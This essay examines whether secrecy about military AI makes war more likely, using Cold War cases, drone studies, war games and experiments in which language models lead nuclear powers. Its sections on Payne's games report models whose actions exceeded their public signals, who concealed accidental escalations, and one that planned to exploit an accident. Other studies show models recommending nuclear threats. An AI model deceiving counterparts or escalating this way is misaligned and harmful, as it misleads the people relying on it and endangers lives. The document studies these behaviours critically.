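In the mid-1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was building long-range bombers much faster than the United States. This "bomber gap" did not exist. Naval Gazing's *Military Spaceflight Part 2* traces the mistake to a lack of information. The Soviet Union closed vast areas to travellers, falsified maps and named military sites after cities dozens of kilometres away. For many years the West's best maps of the country came from German aerial photographs taken during the Second World War.

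In the usual account, ten Soviet bombers flew past an air show near Moscow in July 1955, turned round out of sight and flew past again with eight more, so foreign observers counted 28. It is uncertain how much this contributed to the US overestimate of Soviet bombers, because American analysts were also guessing at the output of factories they could not see. American U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet territory in July 1956 and found far fewer bombers than the US Air Force had estimated.

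If Soviet leaders hoped to win concessions by making their air force look larger, they miscalculated. Americans believed the bluff, if it was one, and Congress voted extra money for American bombers, which left the Soviet Union facing a stronger opponent. The case is better evidence that false estimates feed arms races than that they cause wars.

Soviet warships made a similar impression in later decades. Holmes recounts the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet designers crowded missiles, guns and antennae onto the upper decks in plain view, while American designers put missiles in silos inside the hull. The American ships were better but looked less impressive. A display of AI-guided drones could mislead observers in the same way.

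Better pictures corrected the bomber estimate because the error was in the number of bombers. Muszyński-Sulima (2023) argues in *Cold War in Space* that satellites later ended the early Cold War's general shortage of intelligence.

### Drone strikes in Pakistan

Lindsay argues that fighting with machines can make a government look unwilling to take casualties, and cites Gartzke and Walsh (2022) as evidence. *The drawbacks of drones* examines how militant attacks changed after strikes in the longest-running drone campaign, the American one in Pakistan.

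Strikes that killed militants led to more terrorist attacks on civilians in cities and did not reduce attacks on government targets. Civilian deaths from the strikes had no detectable effect on terrorism, which counts against the common view that anger over those deaths drives the violence.

Gartzke and Walsh attribute the pattern to the militants' displacement rather than to American resolve. The strikes pushed militants out of the countryside and into cities, where they did not know the ground and the government was stronger. Civilians were easier to attack than soldiers or police. An earlier chapter, Walsh (2018), in *Is Technology the Answer*, suggests another motive, that militants wanted to signal to current and potential supporters that they could still fight.

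The study is a poor test of Lindsay's idea for other reasons too. Most of the victims were Pakistani, and killing Pakistani civilians reveals little about how many American deaths the United States would accept. A better test would compare drone strikes with similar attacks by piloted aircraft or ground troops. If militants responded to both in the same way, the absence of American soldiers could not explain their response to drones.

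Researchers also disagree about whether the drones increased violence overall. *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* links the programme to about 9 to 13 fewer insurgent attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month in the part of Pakistan where it operated. That area had about 21 attacks and 100 casualties a month in the year before the programme. CISAC's *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited* also finds that the strikes of 2004 to 2014 weakened al-Qaeda and the Pakistan Taliban. These findings and Gartzke and Walsh's could all be true if some of the violence moved from the targeted area to the cities.

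None of this evidence shows how a state would interpret a rival's use of machines. Militants under drone attack are mostly trying to survive and keep their supporters, while a government in a crisis can study its rival's budget, alliances and past wars to judge how determined that rival is.

### Hopes of a quick victory

New weapons may also cause wars by making leaders overconfident. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* argues that aggressors often attack because they believe a new technology will bring a quick, easy victory. In 1914 Germany counted on its railways and industry to defeat France quickly so that it could then turn on Russia. The United States expected helicopters and bombing to defeat the Viet Cong, and in 2003 the Bush administration hoped that precision weapons would make the war in Iraq easy. According to the essay, AI may be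 especially tempting because it could seem to offer a way to eliminate an enemy's leaders at the start of a war.

These examples make the danger plausible, but they don't show how common it is because they are all wars and leave out the states that acquired new weapons and stayed at peace. Some of the false hopes also came more from an earlier success than from a new weapon. Hitler's victory over France in 1940, for example, persuaded him that he could beat the Soviet Union before his troops needed winter coats.

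The argument also differs from the one about private information. France and Russia knew about Germany's railways, and American helicopters were well known too, but the leaders misjudged what this equipment could achieve. In the bargaining model, one badly overconfident government is enough to prevent a deal, even if the other side's estimate is exactly right.

More openness would not necessarily correct that kind of mistake. For AI, the historical warning applies most clearly to a government that has seen its systems succeed in a small operation and assumes they will do as well in a large war.

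### Ukraine in 2022

Russia began gathering troops around Ukraine in late 2021, where satellites could see them. In January 2022, the month before Russia invaded, Early and Gartzke wrote that Russia could no longer surprise Ukraine with a large invasion, and that the size of the force it would need without surprise "could give Putin pause".

Early and Gartzke wrote afterwards in 360info that American and British officials had in several instances predicted how, when and where the attacks would come, and that Russian commanders had to adjust their plans as a result. But many observers had thought Putin was bluffing, because Russia was using the threat of invasion to make demands of NATO. A military build-up is expensive, which should make it a convincing signal, but this one was consistent with both an attempt to extract concessions and a plan to attack. Satellites showed where the troops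 were but not which of these Russia intended.

Early and Gartzke compare satellites to security cameras, which still record some crimes because they don't deter every criminal. They are right that one failure does not refute a statistical tendency. Still, this case was a demanding test of their theory. The build-up was unusually visible and the target had its own satellite in orbit by January, yet the attack went ahead.

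Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine began with a gross misjudgement. Russian columns stalled on the roads to Kyiv, and Russia withdrew from the north within weeks. Brookings suggests that Putin may have expected a repeat of the easy seizure of Crimea in 2014. Many Western officials, with some of the best intelligence in the world, also expected Kyiv to fall quickly. They knew the number and location of Russian tanks, but not how well either army would fight.

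Russia's misjudgement of Ukraine in 2022 resembles its misjudgement of Japan in 1904. Ukraine probably knew more about its own readiness than Russia did. During the invasion it also received satellite pictures and intelligence from the United States, which Russia would have struggled to allow for in advance. But Moscow's internal estimates are not public, so nobody can tell whether its leaders lacked evidence of Ukraine's strength or ignored it. Proof of that strength could have helped only if they lacked the evidence.

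AI-enabled armies also need fuel, vehicles and ammunition, so satellites would still expose an invasion force, but the images would not show a government how that force would fare against resistance.

### Wars that secrets do not explain

The invasion also fits the commitment-problem explanation of preventive war, in which private information plays little part. Moscow demanded that NATO not admit Ukraine. If Russian leaders believed that Ukraine would become harder to coerce as its ties with the West grew, they had a reason to attack before that happened, and no Ukrainian promise could have fully reassured them.

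The length of the war in Ukraine is even harder to explain by secrecy. By the summer of 2022, Russia and Ukraine had learned a great deal about each other's armies, yet the fighting went on for years. Similarly, the armies on the Western Front knew each other well after the battles of Verdun and the Somme in 1916, yet they fought for nearly two more years. A commitment problem explains such wars better than secrecy does.

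Defenders of the informational theory have a partial answer. Armies keep some plans and weapons secret during a war, and neither side knows at the outset how much the other will endure. A war could also begin because of false expectations and then continue because distrust prevents a ceasefire, long after both sides have corrected those expectations. On that view, the length of a war is weak evidence of why it broke out.

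Leaders may also want a war that is bad for their country. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* notes that politicians sometimes fight to rally the public behind them or gamble on a war to save their careers. A reader's comment on the post adds that a dictator facing unrest might gain even from losing a war, because defeat could help him rally support and consolidate power. An accurate forecast of the war would therefore not deter him.

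## Experiments and war games with human players

In an experiment, researchers can ask participants what they believe about a rival and change one fact at a time, whereas historians can only guess what Russian leaders believed about Ukraine in 2022. The drawback of experiments is that participants will not have to fight a war.

### A nuclear threat carried out by a computer

A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite retaliation, and the rival knows the leader could back down at the last moment. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether people find such a threat more believable when a computer will carry it out. A computer's launch decision doesn't depend on the consequences of a nuclear war unless someone has programmed it to. Switching on an automatic launch system therefore makes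 it harder for a leader to back down than making a public vow does. But the system could launch by mistake, regardless of the leader's resolve.

The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Dead Hand. Once switched on, it used sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it found one and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. Dead Hand was for retaliation, whereas Schwartz and Horowitz studied an invader that uses automation to protect its gains.

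The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. One group of British participants read that Putin would make the final decision. Another read that Russia's AI would make it, launching automatically if it detected a NATO attack. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

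Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on two samples of the public and one sample of Members of Parliament (MPs). The table shows the effect of automating the threat.

| Participants | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO struck | Support for striking | Belief that Russia would launch by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
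| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

In the first survey, 20 percent of participants strongly opposed a NATO strike when the threat was automated, compared with 11 percent when it was not. More than 40 percent in each group still supported a strike, and the researchers suggest this was partly because some thought Russia was bluffing. The second survey left out the sentence about a computer making the final decision, so participants could imagine Putin overriding the system. They also found the automated threat more believable, but unlike in the first survey, they were not significantly more willing to give way to it.

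The fear of accidents complicates the result. NATO's decision should depend on how much more dangerous it is to strike than to hold back. If automation adds about 12 points to the chance of nuclear use after a strike and about 13 points to the chance without one, the extra danger from striking is no greater than before. A rational government would then have no new reason to back down, unless doing so would get the system switched off sooner. Schwartz and Horowitz think the fear of an accident might persuade the target to back down, which makes most sense if the danger lasts only as long as the crisis.

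The MPs' responses are harder to explain. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 percent whether or not the threat was automated, yet automation made them less willing to strike. One explanation from Schwartz and Horowitz is that the MPs were less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. This requires MPs to dislike the uncertainty itself, since someone who cared only about the average outcome would act the same however sure they were of the 39 percent. The other explanation is that MPs thought an unprecedented threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters.

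The design may also have contributed to this result. The sample was small, so each MP read both versions, in random order, and could probably tell what the researchers were comparing. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that finds such designs reliable, but the public surveys avoided the problem by showing each person only one version.

Because trusted intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat, participants did not have to wonder whether the automatic system was a bluff. The experiment does suggest that if people give way to an automated threat more readily than to an ordinary one, a government could gain by announcing such a system and secretly keeping an override. A rival that understood this would discount the announcement. For example, if the public in the first survey had thought the claim as likely to be false as true, the 12-point effect might have shrunk to about 6 points.

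Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could make its claim more believable by demonstrating the system or by staking its leader's reputation on a public statement. A demonstration would only partly help, because it could prove that the system works but not that nobody can stop it.

### Machines as a sign of resolve

Lindsay argued that a government that sends machines to fight may look unwilling to take casualties. Giving a machine the decision to launch can make the government look more willing, because it puts its own cities at risk. Automation can therefore signal weak resolve if it protects a state from the consequences of fighting, or strong resolve if it makes them harder to escape.

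An early war game, reported in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), produced some evidence of both effects. It suggested that crewed systems may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones, which fits Lindsay's argument, but that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. During the conflict, players set their weapons to different levels of autonomy to show how determined they were. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to unintended escalation.

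RAND called this work exploratory, and the game predates today's language models. Its main findings concern autonomy and speed rather than what each side knew about the other's AI. They are still a useful warning about signaling by giving up control, because a player who chose high autonomy to look determined could also end up in a larger fight by accident.

### Not knowing a rival's AI

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) came closer to testing hidden military strength in two exercises in early 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years of experience in national security. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes how they advised an invented country, Green, whose ally was disputing waters with a rival called Purple. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike.

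CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except for the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group knew how capable the AI was, while the other knew that Purple had military AI but not how capable it was or how Purple's leaders used it. CSIS had scripted Purple's moves, so Purple became more aggressive in each of three rounds whatever the players did.

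In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 that ranged from quiet diplomacy to military pressure. On average, the players who knew about Purple's AI and those who did not chose about equally forceful responses. Those who knew chose more of the mildest responses (10, compared with 4). Those who did not know chose more responses of moderate force (23, compared with 14), partly to test what Purple could do. They also put more effort into diplomacy because they wanted each side to understand the other's AI.

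Purple then attacked Green's ally, and the players had to decide which part of Purple's military network to hit. Those who knew about its AI talked about slowing the crisis by confusing the systems that advised Purple's leaders. Those who did not preferred to destroy weapons, because they could not tell how Purple made its decisions. Some of them worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI with old data and make its advice worse. These differences in targets were not statistically significant.

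In the third round, Purple launched conventional strikes on Green itself, including its early-warning radars. This time the groups' responses differed significantly. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes, while players unaware of it retaliated harder with conventional weapons, hoping that a strong blow would end the fighting. Both groups gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation.

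This CSIS finding is the most direct evidence here that uncertainty about a rival's AI can make experienced people more aggressive, but it is weak. CSIS reported six main comparisons between the groups and found a significant difference in only one. If knowing about the AI had no effect, six independent tests at the usual 5 percent level would produce at least one significant difference about a quarter of the time. The players also discussed the crisis within their groups, so one persuasive player could have influenced several answers.

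The comparison is also hard to interpret because CSIS describes the AI capabilities in the first group's briefing as both known and balanced. Those players may have been more restrained because they knew that Purple was not ahead, rather than because they were certain about the capabilities. Testing some players who knew that Purple was ahead and others who knew that it was behind would have separated the two explanations. CSIS recommends testing more levels of AI capability with more players.

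The game also left out the incentive to misrepresent, because Purple was scripted and could not gain by exaggerating or hiding its AI. Green could not offer to divide the disputed waters and see whether Purple accepted. The exercise therefore tested how people respond to missing intelligence, which is only one part of the bargaining problem.

### Games about an AI race

In other games, several teams compete to build advanced AI. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) describe patterns that facilitators saw in 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, over four years, and conclude that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is essential for avoiding catastrophe. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race to superintelligence, teams that fall behind in the game regularly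 turn to direct military conflict.

These attacks need not involve any secrets. They may reflect the commitment problem behind preventive war, which more openness about AI progress could make worse. The facilitators' observations do not test that possibility. A test would require matched sessions that differed only in whether teams could see each other's progress.

The moderator's beliefs also affect the outcome. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. This was an assumption in the game, though it may well be right. A moderator who thought the ban would make China more cautious could have led the same players to a more peaceful ending.

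A later RAND exercise, *Infinite Potential*, dealt more directly with claims that were hard to check. Participants considered an American response to a large Chinese AI programme whose timetable implied that Chinese AI had reached a certain level. An American company also made its own claims about AI while asking for government support. Participants had to judge whether to believe either claimant, and they stressed that the government needed its own expertise to understand frontier AI at home and abroad.

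Such a company could mislead its own government even if the rival were honest, just as a contractor could by overselling military AI. But the exercise does not show how much the doubt changed participants' advice. That would require comparing them with people who knew the truth about the Chinese programme.

Any game about AI also needs a comparison game without it, because people misread each other anyway. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, recalls a closed-door crisis simulation with American and Chinese teams. The Americans thought they were signalling restraint, while the Chinese saw preparations for combat. If the teams had been using AI, observers could easily have blamed it for the misunderstanding.

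### How to test hidden AI strength directly

None of these studies lets one side learn how strong its AI is, hide or exaggerate that strength, and then bargain with a rival that has to guess. An experiment could do this with the single-offer game. Pairs of players would divide a sum of money, and a coin toss would decide whether player B's AI was strong or weak. Player A would propose a division, and B would accept it or fight a war that cost both players money. Players would keep what they won, so B could profit from a successful bluff and both would feel the cost of a war, at least a little.

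In one group of pairs, both players would know the result of the coin toss. In a second group, neither would. In a third, only B would know, and it could say anything it liked about the result. With the numbers from the original example, self-interested players should always settle in the first two groups and fight half the time in the third. A fourth group could test Lindsey's explanation of why states keep secrets by letting B prove its strength but then letting A prepare a countermeasure.

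This would test the bargaining theory, but not whether AI makes any difference. To test that too, some pairs in every group would read that B's possible advantage came from AI, and others that it came from extra missiles, with the same odds of winning. If the two kinds of pairs behaved differently, the cause would be how people think about AI, since the bargaining problem would be identical.

The experiment would need many more players than most war games have. If secrecy raised the share of pairs that fought from 30 to 50 percent, researchers would need about 93 pairs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The first three groups alone would require more than 550 people, whereas 107 national security experts played through a fictional US–China crisis in *Human vs. Machine* (2024).

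Most of the players could be members of the public. Schwartz and Horowitz cite political scientist Joshua Kertzer's review of 162 paired experiments, which found that elites generally respond to experimental changes in the same way as the public. The MPs in Schwartz and Horowitz's own study were a partial exception, because automation did not make the threat more believable to them. Researchers would therefore still need to repeat the experiment with a smaller group of officials.

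## Experiments with AI models as crisis leaders and forecasters

Researchers struggle to recruit enough officials for a large experiment, but a language model can play the same crisis hundreds of times and write out its reasoning before every move. These experiments provide evidence about how models bluff, threaten and forecast. There is much less evidence about what a government would do with a model's advice.

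### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had the larger and more accurate nuclear arsenal, and the other had far more troops.

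On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only written descriptions of them. They also saw how well their rival's signals had matched its actions over the last five turns, and a record of its worst deceptions before that.

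Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, even an alert, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that an accident would replace its action with one up to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident was told that the action was accidental.

Each side's intentions and accidents were therefore private information, but its military strength was not, because the game showed both sides the balance of forces on every turn. Payne's results are relevant to doubts about resolve, but they can't show how a model would hide or exaggerate the strength of its forces.

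### Signals, actions and predictions

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action more forceful than signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action less forceful than signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Prediction within 50 points of rival's action | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Average prediction error | 85 points | 97 points | 149 points |

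Claude's low-level actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time, but 70 percent of its mid-level actions and 60 percent of its high-level ones went further than it had announced. Payne reads this as a strategy of earning trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later. The passage he quotes as Claude's admission doesn't quite show that, because Claude is giving the explanation the game required for going further than it expected its rival to go, and doesn't mention its own signal.

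The scoring may also explain some of the contrast. An action counted as a match if it fell within 50 points of the signal, and the options are close together at the bottom of the scale and far apart at the top. A model that announced comprehensive sanctions (30 points) and then sent in ground troops (70 points) would have been scored as a match. Among the nuclear strikes, a difference of one step counted as a mismatch.

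Accidents also make it harder to tell how often the models meant to deceive. In Payne's main example of deception by GPT-5.2, the model showed restraint for 18 turns, then announced a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes (a signal of 725) and chose exactly that. An accident turned it into all-out nuclear war, and the example counts the result as the model's action (1,000). There were 46 accidents in the tournament, and the rates in the table imply that models went further than their signals about 105 times. If the table also counts accidental escalation as the model's action, accidents could explain up to two-fifths of those cases.

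A more basic problem with calling the mismatches bluffs is that each model saw its rival's signal only after both had moved, so a false signal could not mislead anyone on the turn it was sent. It could only affect the sender's reputation. Fearon's states bluff to win a concession before the fighting, and the closest equivalent in Payne's games is the conditional threat, a promise to respond if the rival takes some further step. GPT-5.2 issued 241 of these and Claude 34. Rivals de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of all such threats, which Payne takes as a sign that threats mostly failed. He doesn't report how often rivals de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, so we can't tell whether threats made de-escalation more likely, less likely or neither.

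Payne considers the models generally good at predicting each other. He does not compare their predictions with a simple rule, such as assuming that the rival will repeat its last move, so it is hard to know how much insight they required. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its rivals' aggression, and Gemini tended to overestimate it. Between 6 and 11 percent of each model's predictions were at least 200 points too low, and some of these came just before a rival's decisive nuclear escalation.

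### Accidents that nobody admitted

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The game prompted models to consider telling their rival about the accident, but none ever did. Rivals generally interpreted the accidents as deliberate aggression. In one game against itself, Gemini wrote that its accident had made it look more willing to take risks than it was, and that it would use that impression to keep its gains.

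Payne compares the rivals' mistake to the well-known human bias of blaming other people's behaviour on their character instead of their circumstances. The bargaining theory suggests another reason for the silence. Saying "that was an accident" would do little to convince a rival, because a state that had escalated on purpose would say the same. A concession would have been more convincing, but no model ever chose any of the eight options for making one.

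If up to two-fifths of the unannounced escalations were accidents, a rival model that saw one had good reason not to assume it was deliberate and to wait a turn before retaliating.

### Deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline before the 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, when whoever held more territory would win, but half of these ended in an outright win well before the deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. With a deadline, the most extreme action it took in a typical game rose from moving tactical nuclear weapons forward to threatening to destroy cities. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline, partly because it misread GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness.

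Payne suggests that training had made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but only up to a point, and that a deadline could push it past that point. The games can't show whether this is right, because the scenarios varied along with the deadlines. In one scenario, the models were told that the side that hesitated faced annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. A cleaner test would run each scenario with and without a deadline.

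The rules also made a last-minute nuclear gamble sensible. A model that was behind on the final turn was certain to lose if it held back and, unlike a real leader, had no cities or citizens to lose if the gamble went wrong.

Even so, the result suggests that past behaviour can be a poor guide to resolve. A leader who would never use nuclear weapons and one who would use them only at the last moment look the same until that moment. Similarly, a government that tests a model in a slow-moving crisis may learn little about the advice the model would give in a hurried one.

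### Whether credible signals sped up escalation

Payne's "credibility trap" is his most direct challenge to the theory. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other's signals as highly credible, yet they crossed the nuclear threshold by turn 4 and the game ended by turn 7. He concludes that high mutual credibility speeds up conflict, because each side believes the other's threats and escalates with confidence.

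This is based on one game for each pair. GPT-5.2 playing itself was just as credible, and that game ran for all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear alerts. Gemini playing itself had low credibility and went nuclear on the first turn. The Claude and GPT-5.2 pairs also played different scenarios. Three games with conflicting results can't establish whether credibility sped up or slowed escalation.

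The game would have been a poor test of the bargaining theory even with many more rounds. In that theory, a credible signal helps because it shows both sides which deals are better than war. Payne's models could not offer to divide the territory. The territory shifted towards whichever side had chosen the more extreme action, and one side's gain was always the other's loss. War damaged both sides' forces, but the damage did not count against the winner. That left no bargaining range, meaning no deals that both sides would prefer to war, so a believable threat could not help them reach one.

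One part of the finding fits the theory that a state that reveals it is unwilling to fight should expect larger demands. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 signalled restraint and its rivals believed it, so they pressed harder. Credible signals can keep the peace, though on bad terms for the side that sends them. These games had no terms to agree on, and the signals invited attack.

### How often models choose nuclear weapons

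Earlier experiments had found AI models quick to escalate. Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common. *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth and colleagues, found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in the same US–China crisis, and that changes to the scenario affected their choices.

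Payne's best-known result is that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of his games. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), he called the models "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold". His university's announcement, King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), instead gives 95 percent as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals.

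The figure for nuclear use counts any game in which either side chose a limited nuclear strike or any option higher on the scale. Two of the higher options are threats, so a game could count even if neither side fired a nuclear weapon. By Payne's count, models made such threats three times before either side had used a nuclear weapon. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice through accidents.

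Models were less aggressive in a much larger test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers about escalation. Threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent. Both studies tested GPT-5.2.

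Much of the gap between 2 and 95 percent arises because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, in which two models together made about 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the models' reactions to each other, the scoring and the alarming scenarios.

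The options that models are given also affect what they choose. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed answers to some questions and write their own, the models mostly combined options or attached conditions to them. On arms control, the models rejected the listed answers 14 times out of 24, and each time they proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. Payne's models never made a concession, but his list of options did not let them ask for anything in return.

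The models' advice in the benchmark was also unstable. When a model was asked the same question about escalation five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some attempts and something milder on others. In identical situations, models recommended nuclear threats or use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, though some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine. Jensen and colleagues also report that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese (*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, 2026).

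If a rival's AI model were public, a government could give it the same crisis to estimate what advice the rival was getting. Based on these results, the estimate would be rough, because the model's answer varies with the prompt's wording and language, and with chance.

### Whether such games say anything about states

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object to treating games like Payne's as war games. A war game is meant to show how people judge a situation under pressure, and why. Games between models produce data about models, but people still make the decisions in nuclear crises. Panda and Reddie also think the escalation is unsurprising. The classic books on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, and much less has been published on how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness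 to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private.

If Panda and Reddie are right about the training texts, governments' incentive to misrepresent their resolve may also distort AI models' judgments. A model trained on nuclear threats may take them more literally than a rival's officials, who know the threats are partly for show, and could then overestimate how far a government would go.

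Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He argues that it is still worth knowing how models reason, because they already help with military analysis and will probably do more to assess escalation and select targets. He also suggests that models could play thousands of crises that no researcher could stage with people, but only after researchers establish where models reason as people do and where they don't. His study does not establish this, since no people played the same game, and Jensen and colleagues also have no human answers to compare with their models' answers. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings. Newer models have since replaced the three he tested.

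The criticism is right about what the games measure. They are weak evidence that AI-enabled states would use nuclear weapons, but somewhat better evidence that a model's advice can change sharply with the deadline, the options it is given and the name of the country.

### Forecasting a war as it happened

Advising a leader also means predicting what will happen. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* tested AI forecasts of the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. It gave five models the news published up to each of 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, then asked them for the probability of various developments. The war started after the models' training ended, so they could not have memorised the outcome.

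The score for each of the 42 questions was 1 minus the distance between the forecast and the outcome. A model that gave an 80 percent chance to something that happened scored 0.8. The models averaged 0.72, compared with the 0.5 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time.

| Subject of the questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Energy and economic effects | 0.79 |
| Outbreak and first retaliation | 0.74 |
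| Escalation and the entry of other countries | 0.67 |
| Leadership and political signals | 0.67 |

The models did best on questions about economic effects and worst on questions about what governments would do. In terms of the bargaining model, this suggests that AI may be more useful for estimating the costs of war than for judging resolve. But the economic questions may also have been easier. One was whether attacks on oil tankers and refineries could make oil prices volatile, which has an obvious answer.

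The scoring also rewards overconfidence. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70 percent likely can expect to score 0.58 by saying so and 0.70 by claiming to be certain. The researchers warn against ranking the models by these scores, and they did not compare the models with human forecasters or a simple statistical rule.

On the eve of the strikes, all the models judged that an attack was likely. Yet when next asked whether Washington might prefer sanctions or diplomacy, GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model gave a lot of weight to reports of progress at talks in Geneva and treated the military build-up mainly as leverage. Observers of Russia's build-up around Ukraine made a similar mistake. A state that plans to attack has a strong incentive to keep talking, and a model that relies only on the news gets the information both governments choose to show. Later, the Gemini model overestimated the chance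 that Britain would join the war, apparently because opposition politicians were demanding it.

The models also expected a short crisis at first. Before the strikes they predicted a fairly quick diplomatic settlement, and in the first days of fighting they mostly expected the worst to be over within weeks. By 6 March they were predicting a fragile pause after one or two months and a much longer wait for any lasting settlement. In bargaining, a government that expects a short war will underestimate the losses and expense of fighting and demand more in a settlement.

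None of the questions was about who would win or how much each side would lose, so the study does not test the estimates that Kreps's simulators would need to provide.

### From a model's advice to a state's decision

If one AI model overestimated a government's chance of winning a war, the error could push a second model that relied on the estimate towards advising the government's leader to fight. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked an older model, GPT-4o mini, how strongly it favoured military action in five invented crises, on a scale from 0 to 100. Raising the stated chance of a quick victory from at most 30 percent to at least 70 percent added about 23 points. Most of the other models he tried also gave this factor great weight, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the reverse.

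In the bargaining theory of war, a state with a high chance of victory can usually demand a better deal instead of attacking. Chupilkin asked the models only whether to invade and gave them no chance to make an offer, so it is unclear whether they would have bargained instead.

None of this shows that leaders would listen to AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to hand a nuclear decision to a machine or follow its advice blindly. It cites a review of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The argument is persuasive about the order to launch but less reassuring about earlier estimates, such as how strong the enemy is and whether it is bluffing, because leaders have always depended on their staff for those.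 The essay also predicts that AI will make war more likely by adding to human misperception.

To measure that effect, researchers would have to use human participants again. They could give officials the same crisis and intelligence, let half of them consult a model, and compare the two groups' offers to the other side. If some of the models were secretly set to overstate the chance of victory, the results would also show how much that error changed the officials' offers.

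## What rivals can observe of each other's AI strength today

Recent wars and the AI race between the United States and China show how much outsiders can find out about a state's AI. What they fail to find out may be private information, which the state knows but its rivals don't, and this can prevent a deal. It may also be something neither side knows, which doesn't necessarily prevent one. A government can also be ignorant of something that nobody hid from it, in which case more openness from its rival would not help.

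### Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine use AI to process data and select targets, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Ukraine publicises much of this. Its deputy defence minister said in 2025 that AI analysed more than 50,000 video streams from the front every month. CISS, a strategic studies centre in Islamabad, reports that more than 200,000 Ukrainian defence personnel use a command system called DELTA. Ukraine is also developing software to process information from the whole 1,200-kilometre front and advise commanders.

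These figures measure how much AI Ukraine uses, not how well it works. To judge its performance, an outsider would also need to know how many tanks the software missed, how many decoys it misidentified as real targets, and how much longer human analysts would have taken. Ukraine presumably knows some of this and has good reason to keep it secret, since Russia could use a list of the software's mistakes to hide its own vehicles. Russia can still infer part of this private information from which of its vehicles Ukraine hits.

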